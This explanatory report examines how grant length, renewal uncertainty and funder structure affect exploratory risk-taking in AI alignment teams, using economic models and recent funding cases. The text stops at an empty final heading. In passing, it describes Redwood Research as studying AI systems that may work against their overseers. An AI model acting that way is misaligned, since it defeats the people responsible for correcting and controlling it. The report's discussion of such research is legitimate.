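# Designing alignment research teams for risk-taking under short and uncertain funding

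## What makes research risky for a team on short or uncertain funding?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and society intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Researchers build tests for deception and other unwanted behaviour, study the internal workings of trained models, and look for training methods that would keep a system honest where nobody can check its work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have alignment teams, though Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* put safety staff at under 5% of the workforce at each of five large AI companies. Britain employs alignment researchers at its AI Security Institute. Others work at universities and nonprofits, and a few independent researchers live on stipends from charities, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026). *AI safety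 field growth analysis 2025* estimated that there were about 600 full-time posts in technical AI safety, a category somewhat wider than alignment.

Much alignment research is funded by grants with an end date, or by companies that could stop paying for it. Some of the ideas most worth trying will probably fail, and a team that must soon account for its money has a reason to avoid them. Most of the evidence on how much this discourages risk-taking comes from other fields, chiefly biomedical science. Even there, the evidence is more limited than one might expect. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser note in *Designing Scientific Grants* (2024) that economists have paid limited attention to grants.

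### Exploration and exploitation

The standard terms come from organisation theory. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) contrasted exploring new possibilities with exploiting old certainties, and observed that the returns from exploration are less certain and take longer to arrive.

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, gave the distinction an exact form. A worker has two methods. The conventional one succeeds with a known probability, p₁. The new one succeeds with a probability p₂ that nobody knows, so the worker has only an expectation, E[p₂], which a trial will raise or lower. Manso calls the new method exploratory when

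E[p₂] < p₁ < E[p₂ | success]

The new method looks worse than the conventional one before anyone has tried it, but better after a single success. Suppose the conventional method works 50% of the time. The new one works either 90% or 10% of the time, and the worker thinks there is a 30% chance that it's 90%. The new method's expected success rate is then only 34%. After one success, that estimate rises to about 74%.

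Exploration means trying an approach whose success rate is unknown in order to learn whether it beats the known one. Exploitation means continuing with an approach whose success rate is roughly known. The distinction doesn't depend on difficulty, so a hard, expensive project with familiar odds is still exploitation.

An alignment team exploits when it runs a working method of automated red teaming, in which one AI system probes another for harmful behaviour, on each new model. The team knows roughly how often this turns up something worth reporting. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap that would take exploration to fill. A judgement that a model is safe will rest on many pieces of evidence, and if these share assumptions, they can all be wrong together. Existing proposals for supervising AI research, such as having AI systems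 debate each other in front of a judge, lack a good way to combine such evidence. A team trying to devise one could not estimate its chances of success.

### Idea risk, timing risk and funding risk

People who call a research project risky may have any of three events in mind.

Idea risk is the chance that the approach does not work. The team in the last example might find after a year that no scheme of the kind it planned can handle shared errors. That would be disappointing, but other teams could use the result if somebody wrote it up.

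Timing risk is the chance that the approach works too late for anyone to use it. A method for checking a model has to exist before the company decides whether to deploy that model. The full automation of AI research may also set a more general deadline. According to Arb Research, leaders of large AI companies have named dates for it from mid-2027 to 2035. A five-year alignment project starting now would end after the earliest of those dates but before the latest.

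Funding risk is the chance that the team loses its money, or its members lose their jobs, regardless of how the research is going. Venture capitalists call a similar risk "financing risk", the chance that a sound project cannot raise its next round of capital.

These three risks can occur separately. A company can close a team whose method works, and a team with ten years of secure funding can spend all of them on an idea that fails. A funder can't make a bad idea work, but it can change what happens to the team when the idea fails. If early failure is grounds for ending the grant, idea risk becomes funding risk, because the researchers' salaries then depend on the idea's early success.

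A funder can bear the risk of failure much more easily than a team can, because it can spread that risk over many projects. Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, imagine 200,000 projects that cost $1 million each and have a tiny chance of leading to a cure for cancer. Hardly anyone would pay for one of them alone, but together they have an 87% chance of producing a cure if their successes are independent. (The chapter prints the individual odds as 0.00001 percent, but the 87% follows only from a probability of 0.00001, or one in 100,000.) A funder can hold a portfolio of this kind, though rarely on this scale, while a team of six people can take on only one project, or perhaps two.

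Independence between projects is a large assumption, though. For many years the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) put most of its Alzheimer's money into one hypothesis, that clumps of a protein called beta-amyloid cause the disease, and drug candidates based on it failed repeatedly. Twenty alignment grants that all rest on the same assumption about how future models will work would spread the funder's risk much less than twenty independent ones.

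### A short horizon and an uncertain one

A team's funding horizon is the period for which a funder has committed money to it. The horizon may be short, with a known end, or uncertain, because renewal or the funder's own money is in doubt. Short and uncertain horizons create different incentives, though researchers complain about them together.

A team with a guaranteed grant can be more likely to finish a long project than a team whose funding lasts longer on average but has to be renewed. Suppose one team has a guaranteed two-year grant with no prospect of renewal, and another has a one-year grant that its funder renews four times out of five, which gives it five years of funding on average. Each team is considering an 18-month project that will yield nothing presentable until it is finished. The first team can certainly complete it. The second team will have no results to show at its first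 review, in month 12. Its chance of completing the project is 80% at best, and lower if the funder looks at results.

For a 30-month project, the advantage reverses. The guaranteed grant ends six months too soon, while the renewable one has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of being renewed at both reviews. A sensible team on the guaranteed grant would therefore accept long periods without results to show, but would turn down projects that outlast the grant. On the renewable grant, it might well take on a long project if it could show a finished piece of the work every year.

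The risk depends largely on why renewal is uncertain. If the funder bases renewal on results, researchers have a reason to produce results that the funder can count. Azoulay and Li warn that basing renewal on publication counts may lead scientists to squeeze papers out of weak projects they should abandon. If the funder's own plans are uncertain, publishing more papers won't help. For example, The Alignment Project, an international fund backed by the UK's AI Security Institute, companies, charities and other governments, gave summer 2026 as the expected date for new applications on its web page *Our priority research areas*, but later announced that it was unlikely to run a similar program that year. A team facing that kind of uncertainty can only protect its runway, meaning the months it can operate on money it already holds, and avoid commitments it might be unable to keep.

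In 1937 Alan Gregg, an officer of the Rockefeller Foundation, wrote in a memorandum that the "hesitant uncertainty of short-term grants" made a mockery of long-term planning. Like most critics today, he objected to the shortness and the uncertainty together.

### Who can end the money, and on what grounds

How long funding lasts is separate from what it pays for. José Luis Ricón points out in *Fund People, not Projects V* (Nintil, 2021) that a funder could support a person for a year to do anything at all, or a project for twenty years without asking for interim reports. Alignment teams receive research money in four main forms, and the practical difference between them is who can stop the funding.

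A person-based grant funds a researcher on the basis of their record and general direction, and leaves them free to change course. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, pays its investigators this way, and they are the subject of the best-known study of funding terms. The funder can end the support, but normally only at a scheduled review some years off, and on broad grounds. Azoulay and Li describe HHMI's first renewal decision as rather lax and concerned mostly with whether the scientist has used the freedom to branch out, so the failure of one idea in the second year does not affect it.

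A project-based grant is money for a specified piece of work with stated deliverables. The funder can refuse to renew it, and under stricter terms can stop paying midway if the team misses a milestone. The Alignment Project's *Application Guidance* sets fairly strict terms, with the fund paying monthly in arrears on condition that the team submits milestone reports. A team on such terms needs some financial reserves of its own to begin. If it learns in month four that its approach won't work, it has to persuade the funder to accept a different plan or carry on delivering what it promised.

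Core support goes to an organisation as a whole, and its leaders decide how to spend it. The funder decides whether to keep supporting the organisation, and may withdraw because it is dissatisfied with the overall record or because its own finances have changed. The director decides which projects continue and can move staff from a closed project to another one, so nobody need lose their job when an idea fails. The Rockefeller Foundation's scientific grants worked roughly like this, with university departments as the main recipients, until the Great Depression forced the foundation to suspend them, even though the quality of the departments had not changed. The foundation then turned to project grants, typically of about $6,700 a year for three years.

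A research team inside a company doesn't apply for its budget, which often has no end date. Executives can cut the budget at any time because of a change of strategy, a bad quarter, or a disagreement about the team's purpose, so the team's horizon is uncertain even when the company is rich. The closest well-described arrangement is the public research institute, where, as Azoulay and Li explain, money passes down a hierarchy to a laboratory director, who divides it among projects. Leaders in such a hierarchy may know more about the quality of the work than outside reviewers could, but they are also open to lobbying, since one group's gain is another's loss. Azoulay and Li knew of no empirical evidence on whether this arrangement works better or worse than outside grants. This gap matters for alignment because so many of the field's researchers work inside companies.

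### Why good work is hard to recognise

All of these decisions would be easier if funders could see how well a team was doing. In exploratory research they mostly cannot.

Research is risky for a team on short or uncertain funding partly because outcomes are skewed, with a few results accounting for much of the value, often long afterwards. In the 1960s the US National Science Foundation supported work in Yellowstone National Park that led to the discovery of *Thermus aquaticus*, a heat-tolerant bacterium. Azoulay and Li note that critics could easily have called the project wasteful. In the 1980s the bacterium became the basis of the polymerase chain reaction, the technique for copying DNA on which forensic testing now depends. A review after three years, or even ten, would have missed nearly all of the project's value. The skew also makes funding schemes hard to compare, because the average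 project gives little information and the rare successes take many projects and many years to appear.

Funders fall back on proxies, most commonly citations. Citation counts do correlate with later breakthroughs, but researchers notice what a funder counts and adjust their work to it. Bowkis and colleagues describe a further difficulty specific to alignment. Someone working on AI capabilities can train a model, score it on a benchmark and try again. Alignment researchers care about whether a deployed system takes harmful actions that nobody intended, but if a system is dangerous enough, they cannot deploy it to find out. They instead study substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals read from inside the model, and experiments on weaker and safer models. Heavy citation of an alignment paper shows that other researchers found a substitute useful, but it doesn't show whether the work made any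 system safer.

A funder also can't easily tell a failed project from an idle team. In Manso's model, the worker can shirk instead of using either method, and the employer sees only success or failure. As an invented example, suppose a funder suspects one team in ten of idling, and idle teams never produce a result. If a team using a known method succeeds in 80% of years, a year without a result should raise the funder's suspicion from 10% to about 36%. If a team exploring a new idea succeeds in 10% of years, the same outcome should raise it only to 11%. A funder that reacts the same way in both cases will punish many people who were working hard.

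Ricón thinks this problem is exaggerated. He argues on Nintil that even open-ended research produces evidence of progress, such as prototypes, failed experiments and ruled-out hypotheses. Peers who have done similar work can tell whether a researcher is struggling competently, and might even worry about one who was not failing enough. He could think of no long project that reviewers were unable to assess along the way. This seems right for judging whether a team is working carefully, and it gives a funder better evidence than a list of papers. It is harder to judge whether the research direction was worth taking. Bowkis and colleagues include steering a body of research among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Physicists had much better feedback than alignment researchers have, yet they went on believing in the luminiferous aether for most of the nineteenth century.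 A reviewer can probably learn within a year that an alignment team is working hard and carefully, and still have little idea whether its research is promising.

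## How long and how secure is alignment funding today?

The biggest charitable grants in alignment are larger and arrive faster than a year or two ago, and those with a published length run for two or three years. Smaller teams may still have only months of funding. Most of the growth comes from one funder, which expects people who own shares in AI companies to provide much of the next wave of funding.

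### Coefficient Giving's expansion

Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* put 2026 on track for more than $1 billion. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

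These are commitments, and a multi-year grant counts in full in the year it is approved. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even when they may be working against their overseers, is to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which gathers data on AI progress and isn't an alignment team, is to get $68 million over three. That is more than twice what Epoch received from Coefficient Giving in the previous four years, so its average annual income from this source rises from under $8.5 million to almost $23 million.

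Two or three years is enough for ambitious work. An 18-month project with no results until the end would fit within Redwood's grant, and a 30-month one would fit within Epoch's. But Redwood's money will run out in about 2028, and Epoch's about a year later. If Coefficient Giving's other large 2026 grants have similar terms, much of the field will be asking it for renewal at roughly the same time.

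Decisions have also become faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, is setting up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. The funder approved an initial $10 million 12 days after its first conversation with him. Fast decisions help small teams a lot, because a team that will hear within weeks can keep a smaller reserve. But the faster process doesn't lengthen grants, and it makes each decision depend more on the opinions of two people.

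Coefficient Giving wants to move quickly because it thinks powerful AI may arrive within a few years and because it wants organisations to be ready for new donors. Hiring and planning take time, so it considers money received now more useful than money received in two years.

### The Resolution grant

The largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has ever made went to Resolution, a nonprofit that was only a few months old. Researchers from Timaeus and from the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it in June 2026 under the name Sequent, as *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported. Timaeus had started as a small, mostly online nonprofit that applied singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that helps explain how neural networks learn, to alignment. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, led the seven-member founding team, which included Daniel Murfet,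 who had given up a tenured post in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. Two weeks after the launch, they renamed the nonprofit Resolution because a former colleague's startup was already called Sequent, according to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

Resolution's founders wanted one large organisation because they didn't know of any single approach that was very likely to work. Resolution described its program as a portfolio of theoretical and experimental bets, all of which could fail. If superintelligence is a few years away, separate groups that exchange ideas every six months will get through very few rounds, whereas people in one building can talk every day. AI companies may also insist on expensive security before they share their newest models, and a large organisation can spread that cost over many projects. It also gives funders one large organisation to support. Resolution planned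 to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and hoped to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million.

Resolution got $160 million from Coefficient Giving six weeks after their first conversation. The base grant is $108 million, which includes a small budget for Resolution to pass on to other groups. The remaining $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now, though Resolution intends to find others later.

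Few exploratory teams get terms as tolerant as Resolution's. The published conditions concern growth and don't mention research results, so the organisation shouldn't lose any of its $160 million if a research director's idea fails in the first year. Resolution has also said that it will use the money either to make progress or to find evidence that alignment is hard, so a well-documented failure would count as part of the job.

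The grant's hiring condition still creates pressure to recruit quickly, and the new staff will need salaries after the grant ends. Resolution also plans to seek larger sums once it has shown success with "semiautomated" research, in which AI agents do much of the work. Results will matter a great deal then, so the grant seems to postpone the link between idea risk and funding risk.

Neither Coefficient Giving nor Resolution said how long the grant would run when they announced it. Suppose Resolution grows steadily from 15 staff to 60 over two years and then stops growing. If each person costs $600,000 a year, including computing, the base grant would last about three years and nine months. If heavy computing use by AI agents raises that figure to $1 million, it would last about two and a half years. These inputs are guesses, but they make it look very unlikely that the grant would last ten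 years.

Resolution's founders acknowledged that their plan might hurt smaller groups, because it will compete with them for the few experienced researchers who can lead a new team. Resolution doesn't currently plan to take on people who still need a lot of mentoring. It has promised to argue for smaller organisations when it talks to funders.

### Smaller teams

Apart Research, which runs research sprints and helps newcomers become AI safety researchers, was growing until 2025, when it had to appeal to the public for money at short notice. Its general budget depended mostly on Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a pool of donations that makes many fairly small grants. Apart had exceeded the requirements of its previous LTFF grant and was confident of another. By Apart's account, its application was the second-highest rated of those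 its LTFF grantmaker handled, but the fund was itself short of money and turned it down because of the amount requested. Slow replies from funders left Apart little time to seek other funding.

Good performance didn't protect Apart, because the funder was short of money. Apart had also planned its size assuming that its funding would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024, a mistake that many growing organisations could make, and in 2025 the funding didn't rise as expected. In hindsight, Apart thought it might have done better to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer and watch its funders' finances more closely. This is Apart's own account, and its funders might tell the story differently.

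Apart could get money for specific research projects fairly easily, but it struggled to pay for the organisation itself, particularly its work bringing new people into the field. A team in this position can have several well-funded projects and still be unable to keep the staff they all depend on.

Independent researchers are usually funded for even shorter periods. The LTFF has commonly given them stipends of six months or a year. A researcher on a six-month stipend needs two renewals to finish an 18-month project, and will probably apply for the first before the work has produced much.

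Governments could in principle be steadier funders. The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) leads, opened in July 2025 with over £15 million and grew to £27 million as more partners joined. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60, or about one in thirteen of the original applicants, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The average award was therefore about £450,000. If a researcher costs £150,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for three people for one year.

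The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) no longer expects to hold a second round in 2026, though it plans to run other academic grant programs, according to *The Alignment Project*. The plan changed in the same year that members of the team running the fund left to start Resolution. The two events may be unrelated, but a program run by a few specialists is vulnerable when some of them leave, even with government backing.

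### Few funders, and few people to make the grants

Good teams can run short of money even when a funder commits $1 billion a year, partly because investigating grants takes staff. When Coefficient Giving advertised for grantmakers in May 2026, it expected each new one to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. If it hired one person fewer, that money would usually go unspent for another year. It had closed an open call for proposals because it lacked the staff to run the call while also seeking out founders for new organisations.

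One commenter on the advertisement, who had sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for SFF, found this hard to understand. He could immediately name five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. SFF's temporary staff looked into such groups for a month or two and then gave them millions. He argued that Coefficient Giving could copy this method if it worked, and that SFF should stop using it if it didn't.

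In its reply, Coefficient Giving gave several reasons why a group it liked might still be short of money. Some groups were looking for other funders, whose money was scarcer. Some could put more money to good use, but the best alternatives would use it better. Others had received a grant recently, and nobody had had time to check whether they now needed more. The rest were waiting in a queue. Coefficient Giving also said that finding a founder for a missing organisation takes far more staff time than assessing an application.

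The commenter has a point about established groups, since a fairly simple review should be enough to top up a grant to an organisation with a long record. His method would be less useful for new teams with unfamiliar ideas, which do most of the exploring. For teams already at work, the worrying part of the exchange is the queue, because a funder may have the money and think well of the research but still not reach the renewal before the old grant ends.

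Some organisations protect themselves by raising money from several funders. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters, among them Coefficient Giving, SFF and a fund backed by an association of AI companies. FAR.AI hopes that having several funders will let it offer researchers long-term positions and withstand changes in funding.

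Having several funders makes a team more secure only to the extent that the funders' finances don't rise and fall together. Suppose a team has two funders, each with an 80% chance of renewing, and either could keep it going alone. If their decisions are independent, the team has a 96% chance of surviving. If both renew when AI companies' share prices are high and neither does otherwise, the chance is 80%, the same as with one funder.

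### Donations that depend on share prices

The second case is becoming more realistic. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projected in September 2026 that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. As Stan (2026) explained in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, the projection assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would both go public.

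Anthropic set an offer price of $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began on 19 November. The company has put 5% of its shares into a charitable vehicle, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, and it matches shares that employees pledge to charity at up to three for one. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the offer price.

Very little of this can pay an alignment researcher's salary yet. The Public Benefit Fund has no timetable for giving its money away. Most employees who hold shares are barred from selling them for up to 180 days, and the founders for up to a year, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Employees may put their shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no annual payout requirement. Anthropic describes the founders' pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions"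 of intent.

It is also unclear how much of the money will go to alignment. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities working on extreme poverty and animal welfare are preparing for the same money. Even a small fraction would be large by the alignment field's standards, but a team can't hire people on the expectation of receiving it.

The amount also changes daily. Canelakes cites an estimate that the Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match, excluding the founders' pledges, were worth $156 billion at a share price of about $95. Each dollar on the share price is worth about $1.6 billion to charity. The shares closed their first day at $97.17. By 3 December they had fallen just below the offer price, and the next day they rose 11% to $91.88, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More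 Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). On paper, that one-day rise added about $15 billion, roughly fifteen times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

OpenAI's listing is further off. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in early November that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by 1 December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027 and had cut its target for raising money from private investors before the listing from $30 billion to $20 billion, because they had shown less interest than it hoped.

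Older funding sources also have some exposure to AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, although according to Pollard, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft also contributed.

This arrangement has some merit, because if AI companies grow quickly, alignment research becomes more urgent and its donors become richer at the same time. If the companies fail, the danger and the donations may both shrink. But share prices can fall for reasons that have little to do with the technology, such as high interest rates or too much borrowing, and researchers could then lose their jobs while AI systems kept improving. The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest. Stan points out that funding for independent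 scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on their market value. Resolution chose to stay outside these companies partly so that it could speak out if it found that alignment was too hard.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Alignment researchers lost a major funder within days in November 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had launched the FTX Future Fund that February to support work on humanity's long-term future, including the risks from AI. By September the fund reported commitments of more than $160 million. On 10 November its staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

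It is unclear how much of the promised money never arrived. Grantees expecting further payments had to find replacements or make cuts, and some had already hired people or left other jobs. Even grantees who had received their money in full could not safely count on being able to spend it, because administrators of a bankrupt company can sometimes recover payments it made before the collapse. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, decided to return a $1.25 million grant. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed many effective altruism projects, agreed to repay about $27 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

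Open Philanthropy and SFF invited applications from stranded FTX grantees, which helped some of them carry on. But the field as a whole had less money. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI safety and related areas while it reconsidered its standards, and said it would have to be more selective. Even teams that had never received FTX money faced more competition for the remaining funding.

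Companies with several investors had some protection. Conjecture, a London alignment startup, named Bankman-Fried and six other backers when it announced itself in April 2022, so it still had others to turn to.

Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told Pollard that effective altruists had since learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. Resolution has only one funder, so it faces a risk similar to the one many grantees faced in 2022, although its funder's money doesn't come from a fraud. A fall in AI share prices probably wouldn't cancel grants that Coefficient Giving has already signed, or force anyone to pay money back. It would affect the next renewal, so teams with two-year grants would have some time to prepare.

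## Why would a funding horizon change which ideas a team tries?

A team that tries an unfamiliar method will probably have fewer successes in its first year. It benefits later, if it still has money once it knows whether the method works. Whether the method is worth trying therefore depends on how long the funding lasts and what could end it early. Manso analyzed this choice for a worker over two periods, and the reasoning extends easily to a research team with a few years of funding.

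In the earlier example, a known method works 50% of the time, while a new idea has a 30% chance of working 90% of the time and a 70% chance of working 10% of the time. Suppose each attempt takes a team a year. After trying the new idea for a year, the team knows whether it is good, and can go back to the known method if it isn't.

### Three guaranteed years, or two

In the trial year, the team can expect 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 successes, which is 0.16 fewer than the 0.5 it could expect from the known method. In each later year, there is a 30% chance that the team has a new method that works 90% of the time, and a 70% chance that it goes back to the known method. It can then expect 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62 successes a year, which is 0.12 more than if it had never tried the idea.

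With three guaranteed years, exploring yields

0.34 + 2 × 0.62 = 1.58

expected successes, against 3 × 0.5 = 1.50 for the known method. With two guaranteed years it yields 0.34 + 0.62 = 0.96, against 1.00. A sensible team would explore on the three-year grant and play safe on the two-year one, although the idea and its odds are the same. To earn back 0.16 at 0.12 a year, it needs 1.33 years after the trial.

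Manso's worker learns a little less from a trial, because all the worker sees is one success or one failure, and either could be luck. Over two periods, exploring is then worthwhile if

E[p₂] ≥ p₁ / (1 + E[p₂ | success] − p₁)

where, as before, p₁ is the known method's success rate and E[p₂] is the new one's expected rate. In the example the right-hand side comes to about 0.40. This is below 0.5, so it is worth giving up something in the first period for the sake of information. The new idea's 0.34 is still too low.

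Manso also notes that exploring is more attractive in a team, because everyone can use what one member discovers. Suppose one of two researchers spends a year on the new idea while the other uses the known method. If both can adopt the new idea afterwards, they can expect 0.84 successes in the first year and 1.24 in the second. That total of 2.08 is higher than the 2.00 they would expect if both kept using the known method, so two guaranteed years of funding are now enough to make exploring worthwhile.

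### Paying people to explore

The team and its funder stop wanting the same thing once the worker in Manso's model can shirk without being seen. Shirking takes no effort but succeeds less often than either method. The employer sets pay in advance for each possible sequence of results, and looks for the cheapest contract that gets the worker to try the new method, keep using it if it succeeds, and return to the known one if it fails.

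The cheapest contract pays nothing for a success in the first period. People who use the known method succeed early more often than explorers do (50% of the time against 34% in the example), so a bonus for early success would reward people for not exploring. The employer instead pays only in the second period, for either two successes in a row or a failure followed by a success, so a worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

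Sometimes the contract pays the team a reward for failing early. In the example, an exploring team fails in its first year 66% of the time and a conventional team 50% of the time, while two successes in a row are almost equally likely for both, at 28% and 25%. An early failure is therefore better evidence that the team explored than two successes would be. But an idle team would also fail early, so the employer must also offer a larger reward for two successes to make idling unattractive. Few research funders would pay a bonus for failing, but funders can get some of the same effect by continuing to pay salaries after an early failure, since a worker who expects a worthwhile second period has less reason to avoid failure in the first.

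The worker has to believe these promises. If the employer can offer only one period's contract at a time, rewarding success pushes the worker towards the known method, and rewarding failure encourages idling. Manso shows that a series of short contracts can still get the worker to explore if the new method takes little effort compared with the known one, though they cost the employer more than a long contract. If the new method takes more effort than that, no series of short contracts will do so. For routine work, short contracts do just as well as long ones.

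His result on job security is more qualified, because the threat of dismissal makes people work but also makes them avoid methods that might fail. If employees are mainly tempted to stick with the known method, the employer should commit to keeping them after a failure, even if it would then prefer to dismiss them. If they are mainly tempted to idle, the employer should dismiss them more readily than it otherwise would. The model therefore gives less support for protecting the jobs of researchers who enjoy new problems and find routine ones tedious, because they need little encouragement to explore. Tenure does seem to matter in practice, though. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) found that longer grants made professors more willing to take risks only if they had tenure.

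Exploration also requires prompt feedback. If the team in the example used its new idea for all three years without ever learning whether it was good, it could expect 3 × 0.34 = 1.02 successes, far fewer than the 1.50 from playing safe. All the benefit of exploring comes from being able to change course. If a funder can judge the results better than the team can, it should share its judgment without attaching a penalty. Ederer and Manso, in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, found support for the main prediction in a laboratory experiment, where tolerating early failure and rewarding later success led to more innovation than fixed wages or ordinary performance pay.

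Announcing that failure is acceptable may not be enough to get a team to take risks. Manso reports that Bank of America set aside 25 branches to test new services and gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30%, but only 10% of the experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that they were still trying to win over the rest of the bank, which would not accept them if they failed too often. Executives considered raising the target to 40%, but that would not necessarily have eased the leader's worry about how colleagues would react to failures.

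### When results are mostly luck

Holmström (1988), in *Agency Costs and Innovation*, had already argued for weak performance pay in innovative work, for a different reason. In his model, output is effort plus luck, and the worker dislikes having an uncertain income. Tying pay to output encourages effort but also exposes the worker to luck. The best share of output to pay out is

α = 1 / (1 + rkσ²)

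where r measures the worker's dislike of risk, k measures how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome, and σ² is the variance of luck. If r and k are both 1, the share is one half when σ² is 1 and one tenth when σ² is 9. Since luck has so much to do with which exploratory projects succeed, pay should depend very little on a single year's results.

Holmström argued that if pay no longer gives people much reason to work, someone has to watch the work more closely. The supervisor has to rely on judgement, because it is hard to tell from easily documented facts whether an unusual project is going well. In a large organisation, judgement is vulnerable to lobbying and favouritism, so managers tend to fall back on rules and approvals that make unusual projects harder to start.

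Combining routine and exploratory work in one job also makes it hard to set rewards. Consider an alignment team that tests each new model before release and also tries to invent better tests. The company can easily count completed tests. If it rewards them strongly, the team will neglect inventing new ones, but if it weakens the reward, it loses an easy way to motivate the testing. Holmström proposes giving the two kinds of work to different people. He used the argument to explain why small firms seemed to produce more than their share of major innovations, a pattern he acknowledged was debatable. The argument favours a separate exploratory group at an AI company, although the separation might make it harder for researchers to learn which tests fail in practice.

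*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) applies the same concern to AI-assisted science. Researchers already adjust their work to what reviewers reward, and automation lets them do it faster.

Reputation can shorten a team's horizon even when its money is secure for now. Holmström describes managers who choose projects with quick returns because investors judge their ability by recent results. Managers do this even if investors know about it, because a manager who chose slower projects would look worse than the rest. A research director who must raise money in 18 months has a similar reason to prefer projects that will finish in time.

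### Renewal only after a success

Now suppose the team can have up to three years of funding, but the funder renews it each year only if the previous year brought a success. With the known method, the team can expect 0.5 successes in the first year, 0.5² in the second and 0.5³ in the third. If it explores, it reaches the second year only if the trial succeeds, so it can expect 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.5 successes in that year and 0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.5² in the third.

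| Expected successes | Trying the new idea | Known method only |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.340 | 0.500 |
| Year 2 | 0.278 | 0.250 |
| Year 3 | 0.236 | 0.125 |
| Total | 0.854 | 0.875 |

The known method is now slightly better. With a guaranteed grant, a team that discovered its idea was bad could return to the known method, but here the funder closes nine out of ten such teams before they can.

Exploring becomes the better choice if the funder ignores the first year's results. If the funder always pays for a second year, and pays for a third only if the second year produces a success, exploring yields 0.34 + 0.62 + 0.418 = 1.378, compared with 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25 for the known method. The team still faces a results-based review, but only after it has had time to use what it learned.

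In this example, the funder gains almost nothing from strict renewal, even if replacing a team is free. Closing a team frees money for another one, so a strict funder might measure successes per year of funding. Under strict renewal, an exploring team lasts 1.62 years on average and produces 0.53 successes per year, while a conventional team produces 0.50. Three guaranteed years of exploring also produce 0.53 successes per year. Strict renewal also loses the funder some exploration, because the funder would like its teams to explore, but a team that wants as many successes of its own as possible won't.

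But the example leaves out idling, which is one reason to pay in stages. Carnehl and colleagues emphasise that staged grants can promote productive use of the money. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, modelled the resulting conflict between motivating researchers to work and encouraging them to take risks. They assume that other scientists see what a researcher publishes but not how hard the researcher worked or how risky the project was. Rewarding publication then encourages researchers to work, but also to choose projects that are sure to produce a paper.

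In one of Gross and Bergstrom's numerical examples, science progresses fastest when researchers work as hard as they can on projects with a 50% chance of yielding nothing publishable. Researchers who design their own reward system choose a milder one so that their livelihoods depend less on luck. They take less risk, work less hard, and produce about 19% less scientific value. Gross and Bergstrom point out that many funders run programs for risky research but in practice still make past output a condition of new money. They think this may be a reasonable compromise, given how little funders can observe.

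In Gross and Bergstrom's model, the conflict disappears if funders can see effort, even when they can't see risk. Funders can then pay everyone who works hard the same amount whatever the result, and researchers no longer need safe projects to prove they worked. Gross and Bergstrom think that scientists in general have neither the means nor much interest in monitoring one another's effort. A director who works alongside a small alignment team can monitor effort much more easily, and so can an outside reviewer who reads the team's failed experiments, as Ricón suggested. A funder that uses this kind of monitoring has less reason to insist on a success every year.

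### Closure for reasons unrelated to results

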